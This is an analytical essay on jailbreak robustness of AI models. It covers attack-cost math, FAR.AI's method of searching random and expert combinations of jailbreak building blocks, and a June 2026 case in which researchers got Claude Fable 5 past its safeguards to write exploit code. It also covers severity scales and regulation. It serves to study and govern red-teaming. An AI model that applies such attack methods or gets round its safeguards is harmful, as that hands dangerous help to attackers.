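If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the attacker needs 1/p attempts on average. To see why, call this average E. The attacker always makes a first attempt, which fails with probability 1 − p and leaves them where they started. So E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p. If each attempt costs c, the expected cost of a success is c/p.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives recent estimates of p. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, measures how often a jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons. The first column of figures comes from its November 2026 results, and the formulas give the rest:

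| Model | Success rate per attempt | Attempts for a 50% chance | Average attempts needed | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 50 | 71 | 213 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 30 | 43 | 129 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 12 | 18 | 52 |

At a hypothetical price of 10 cents per attempt, a success would cost about $7 on average with GPT-6.2 Astra and $2 with Gemini 4 Neon. These aren't the prices of serious help, because a single success doesn't provide complete instructions for a weapon.

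Real attempts aren't independent either. Someone who repeats a request the model always refuses will never succeed, while an attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than the formula predicts. In public competition results from Gray Swan, 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts succeeded, but only 26% of the 4,508 participants succeeded even once. If every attempt had a 2.8% chance, a person who made 100 attempts would have a 94% chance of at least one success, and the average participant made more than 1,000. So either most people gave up after a few attempts or their chances differed greatly.

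A budget-based constraint limits the chance that an attacker with budget B succeeds:

1 − (1 − p)^(B/c) ≤ ε

If an attacker can spend $10,000 at 10 cents per attempt, keeping their chance of success to 1% requires p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, to be at most about one in ten million. A developer could instead require the expected cost of a successful attack to be at least $10,000, which is much easier because p can then be as high as one in 100,000. But an attacker who spent $10,000 would then have a 63% chance of success, so an expected cost of $10,000 is very different from a minimum cost of $10,000.

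If the attacker gets only one attempt, the constraint is an ordinary limit on the mean, but over the attacker's prompts instead of the deployment distribution P. As the number of attempts grows, the permitted value of p falls toward zero.

### The price of a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, has estimated the cost of attacking several leading models. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) looked for universal jailbreaks covering chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats.

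The researchers assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from research papers, public code and online forums. These include ways to frame a request, additions to it, changes to its form and follow-up messages. More than 100 million combinations are possible, so the researchers tested 1,000 drawn at random, spread evenly over 23 basic strategies, and another 500 chosen by an experienced tester.

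The targets were 360 harmful requests, 72 in each domain. Half asked for technical information that is dangerous in itself, and half had an openly harmful aim. For each model and domain, the test had three stages:

1. Try every combination on 8 requests, and keep it if it works on at least 4.
2. Try the survivors on 24 other requests, and keep those that work on at least half.
3. Try the remaining combinations on all 72 requests. A combination is a universal jailbreak if it works on at least 75% of them.

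The results for the four newest models in the July 2026 report were:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-guided combinations | Average cost by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | At least about $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | At least about $14,200, if one exists |

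A combination counts here if it was universal in at least one domain. The costs for Grok and Gemini are the total spent on the random search divided by the number of jailbreaks found. That implies the search cost roughly $3,700 in total for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini.

Against Grok, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. An attacker would need to try 1.3 combinations on average to find one from the expert's list, compared with 16 from the random list. For Gemini, the averages are 2.2 and 56. The expert favored building blocks that had worked in the past and didn't tailor them to particular models, so a more determined expert could probably do better. The expert's attacks worked best on mostly the same models and subjects as the random ones, which suggests that random search is a reasonable way to find a model's weaknesses.

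The 75% threshold excludes some dangerous jailbreaks. One that worked on 70% of a domain's requests would not count, although an attacker might need only a single answer. Errors by the automated judge make the threshold even harder to reach. Compared with human labels on 600 answers, the judge missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed ones. If those errors were spread evenly, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach a measured rate of 75%. The true number of universal jailbreaks is therefore probably higher than the measured number. However, Timm and colleagues checked whether answers were specific and relevant but not whether they were correct, so some of the jailbreaks may be less useful than they appear.

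Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attacks with different safeguards. When the researchers sent the harmful requests without a jailbreak, Anthropic's filters blocked all of them before Fable 5 could answer. OpenAI's filters blocked 80% to 100% of the biological and cyber requests but at most 20% in the other domains, where GPT-5.6 Sol itself refused.

This test includes no harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would also pass it. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that gives credit both for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. The index combines four public tests with a new one that checks whether refusals hold up under common attacks.

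Another summary measure is the "Resilience Gap" from MLCommons, an industry group that develops benchmarks. It is a model's safety score under normal conditions minus its score under jailbreaks. A model with a smaller gap can still be less safe. For example, a model that scores 60% normally and 55% under jailbreaks has a gap of 5 points, while one that scores 99% and 90% has a gap of 9 points but is much safer in both conditions.

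### What the $14,200 bound means

The lower bound for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol comes from the rule of three. If none of 1,000 random combinations is a universal jailbreak, then with 95% confidence at most about 3 in 1,000 of all possible combinations are. An attacker drawing combinations at random would need to test at least about 330 on average to find one. Timm and colleagues multiply this number by the cost of testing each combination. They assume that the attacker tries each one on 8 requests and confirms promising ones on about 100. When they find jailbreaks, they also adjust for near-duplicates.

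The report's figure of $14,200 is an average, although the report describes it, with 95% confidence, as the least an attacker will have to spend. A lucky attacker could spend far less. If universal jailbreaks were as common as the bound allows, spending $14,200 would give an attacker about a 63% chance of finding one, and spending $1,420 would give about a 10% chance.

The bound is the same $14,200 for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreaks. The figure therefore reflects the size of the test more than the strength of any one model. Testing ten times as many combinations without a success would raise the bound to about $142,000, even with the same safeguards.

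The $58 and $278 figures come from a simpler calculation, so dividing $14,200 by them overstates the difference the test established. By the more detailed method, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain and excluding biology. The $14,200 bound is still at least 69 times Grok's costs and 24 times Gemini's. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's shorter summary, also gives a cost of $24 for breaking Grok's cyber safeguards, compared with $206 by the more detailed method.

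The test's biggest limitation is that it excludes adaptive attacks. Timm and colleagues left them out because of their cost, and acknowledge that they can be especially effective against the best-defended models. The exclusion therefore matters most for the two models that passed. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, an older model whose cyber safeguards the UK AI Security Institute's experts had broken in six hours that spring. OpenAI updated those safeguards between the two tests, so the results don't contradict each other, but a pass on the FAR.AI test can't rule out that a skilled attacker would succeed.

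Of the four forms of constraint, FAR.AI's test is closest to a limit on the mean over an ambiguity set. Each combination defines a distribution of prompts, generated by picking one of the domain's harmful requests at random and applying the combination to it. A model has no universal jailbreaks if its mean failure rate is below 75% under every such distribution. The limit is very loose, and a sample of 1,000 combinations can show only that few break it.

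FAR.AI uses the test to support a "Minimal Standard", which requires that no known or easily found version of these attacks can reliably get dangerous help from a model. Failing is more informative than passing, because it shows that easy, familiar techniques work. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI services. The standard would fully protect the public only if every capable model met it, because an attacker who can't get dangerous help from Fable 5 can try Grok.

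### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government acted on a single reported jailbreak. On June 9, Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model: Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was open to the public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

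Reports soon reached US officials, and CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, writes that they involved researchers at Amazon and several other companies. It also writes that Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from the model, inside or outside the United States. CNAS describes this as the first use of such powers to restrict an AI model. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* notes that the order covered foreign nationals working for Anthropic in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

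Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon and trained a new classifier to block the reported technique. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in more than 99% of cases, and that any answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. According to The Decoder, users had already complained that the first release was too restrictive.

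The government let some US organizations resume using Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the export controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Lutnick reportedly added in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks itself, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity.

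The government also asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI offered the model to a small group of partners first, but said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default.

### Did one narrow jailbreak justify the order?

Anthropic mainly argues that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tried on the exploit, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If this is right, the suspension took Fable 5 away from everyone who used it for harmless work without keeping this help from attackers. Anthropic also called the jailbreak narrow because it unlocked one kind of behavior, most of it useful for routine defense.

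The case for the order depends more on what officials could have known on June 12. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 is the same model with more safeguards, so those safeguards were the main barrier between the public and these abilities. Within three days of release, researchers had found at least one way past them. A narrow jailbreak is some evidence that broader ones exist, and a serious cyberattack can do damage that a later fix won't undo. Officials could reasonably want to stop access first and compare the model with its competitors afterwards.

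CNAS notes that the severity of the jailbreak is still disputed. The comparison with weaker models comes from Anthropic, which had a strong commercial interest in the outcome. But if the comparison is accurate, the reported jailbreak alone was a poor reason for a two-week shutdown, though a short precautionary pause is easier to defend.

The remedy also doesn't clearly address the broader worry, because blocking one known technique is weak evidence that the new classifier would stop altered versions or different attacks. Officials may have relied on other evidence too, since researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says the researchers agreed that both were extremely strong, which would mean the old safeguards were already that strong when the government restricted the model.

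If a single bypass of any severity is enough to block a model, the standard is close to the strictest constraint, one that must hold for every prompt. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. If so, a regulator who applied the standard consistently would have to block every capable model, or act only on the bypasses that somebody happened to report.

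### The safety margin

Anthropic designs its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin. Blocking them makes it harder to elicit the most dangerous behavior with a disguised request.

Suppose a classifier gives each request a risk score from 0 to 100, and dangerous requests score at least 80. If the classifier blocks everything from 80 up, a dangerous request that scores 80 can get through with a disguise that lowers its score by one point. Lowering the threshold to 50 stops that disguise, because the attacker then has to lower the score by more than 30 points, but it also blocks every harmless request that scores between 50 and 80.

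A safety margin works like an ambiguity set around each dangerous request. The classifier still blocks the request under any disguise that changes its score by less than the margin. Anthropic hasn't proved that any particular disguise stays within the margin, and a jailbreak that fools the classifier completely could get past a margin of any width.

For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin larger than in any earlier release. Anthropic later sorted cybersecurity requests into four categories:

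| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large share as a margin |
| Benign | Debugging, installing security updates | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

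Some jailbreaks get only low-risk help from a model. They enter the safety margin but don't reach the behavior that Anthropic most wants to prevent. Anthropic puts all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June 2026 in this group. It distinguishes them from narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unlock one dangerous behavior, and universal jailbreaks, which unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviors.

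The classification depends on where Anthropic draws the lines. An outsider could agree that the Amazon researchers had found only low-risk vulnerabilities but disagree that help with finding vulnerabilities is low-risk. Context also matters, because a list of a system's weaknesses can help its owner repair it or an intruder break in.

### Grading jailbreaks by severity

After the suspension, Anthropic argued that companies and governments needed a common way to judge jailbreaks. It worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which scores each jailbreak on four measures:

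| Measure | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do the same | Expert-level help with severe consequences |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Takes skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

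The sum of the four scores determines a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Evaluators can't lower the level, but they can raise it when the formula underestimates the danger, for instance if a narrow jailbreak reveals a critical flaw in widely used software.

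Mitchell (2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. Anthropic rates a publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behavior across many offensive tasks as CJS-4, and a simple database attack taken from common tutorials as CJS-0.

Ease of weaponization and discoverability roughly correspond to the attacker's budget. A jailbreak that needs many retries has a low p, and one that takes months to find uses more of the budget on the search. The scale also measures how much harm each success makes possible, which the formula for repeated attempts leaves out. It grades jailbreaks that somebody has already found and doesn't limit how many a model may have, so it isn't one of the four forms of constraint. A company can use it to decide how quickly it must respond. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying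 preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

The capability score depends on what else is available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that found the flaw just before then would have scored high, but one that finds it today scores zero because every scanner can detect it.

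This moving baseline makes sense for measuring new harm, but it can weaken the incentive to fix jailbreaks. Suppose one company's model becomes easy to jailbreak and gives anyone expert help. A jailbreak that gets the same help from a better-protected model would then add little new harm, so it would score lower. Each developer could cite the others' failures as a reason not to treat its own as urgent, and the total risk would stay high.

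Anthropic says the Amazon jailbreak gave no capability gain, which would put it at CJS-0. That score may be right, but Anthropic published the draft scale just after a dispute over its own model, so a neutral body would need to test the scoring on other cases. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* that, in FAR.AI's experience, laboratories listen to reports of jailbreaks but contest their severity, set their own deadlines and don't promise to act. A shared scale would help with disputes over severity only if someone other than the developer assigned the score.

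Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported in November that the Frontier Model Forum, a group of leading AI developers, had since taken up the idea and proposed rating jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. Ferreira compares the proposal to CVSS, the standard system for scoring the severity of software vulnerabilities.

### What frameworks and laws require

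Many leading developers publish safety frameworks, which describe when a model becomes dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that some frameworks treat deliberate misuse separately from unintentional harm. It also says that clear thresholds are hard to set in cybersecurity because the same ability helps attackers and defenders, and because what counts as advanced changes as people find and repair vulnerabilities.

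Anthropic used some of the most specific wording on hostile users when it introduced safeguards in May 2025. It singled out "highly effective universal jailbreaks", which extract detailed and accurate information for most questions in a domain. Like FAR.AI's definition, this one averages over questions but considers each technique separately. "Most" implies a threshold of just over 50%, compared with FAR.AI's 75%, so a technique that works on 60% of questions would meet only Anthropic's definition. The definition doesn't specify how long testers must search before a developer can conclude that no such technique exists.

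Safety frameworks have become fuller since then, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* finds that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules about who decides. Without a numerical threshold, an outsider can't tell whether a developer has met its own standard.

Companies can follow the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter calls for safeguards that are sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking. Developers who follow the code therefore can't rely only on an average over ordinary prompts. But the word "sufficiently" leaves open which attacks the safeguards must withstand and how often they may fail.

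California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) works mainly through disclosure. It requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law doesn't set a failure rate, so two companies could comply with very different standards. SB 53 overlaps enough with the EU Code that METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, drew on both for a template framework. METR warns that the template doesn't necessarily reduce risks to an acceptable level.

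A federal executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a multi-agency clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic has promised to let the government test its most capable models and their safeguards before release. Testing can reveal failures, but it doesn't determine how many are acceptable.

| Standard | Closest form of constraint | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI's test | Mean below 75% for every technique in a stated set | Adaptive attacks |
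| Anthropic's 2025 definition of a universal jailbreak | Mean of at most about 50% for every technique | How thoroughly to search |
| Safety margin | Worst case over an ambiguity set around dangerous requests | Which disguises stay within the margin |
| Severity scale | None | How many jailbreaks are acceptable |
| Export controls on Fable 5 | In effect, close to a limit on every prompt | How severe a bypass must be |
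| EU Code of Practice | Mean over an ambiguity set, without numbers | The attacks and the permitted rate |
| SB 53 | None | Almost everything, since developers write their own frameworks |

More precise rules may follow. *AISN #76* cites a Financial Times report that the White House was speeding up work on a systematic process for approving models, with CAISI and the National Security Agency helping to set and monitor the standards. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would have federal agencies define hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires, as they do for nuclear facilities. Independent examiners would work inside the companies to check compliance. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hope to launch an alternative, a standards body without government oversight,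 by early 2027.
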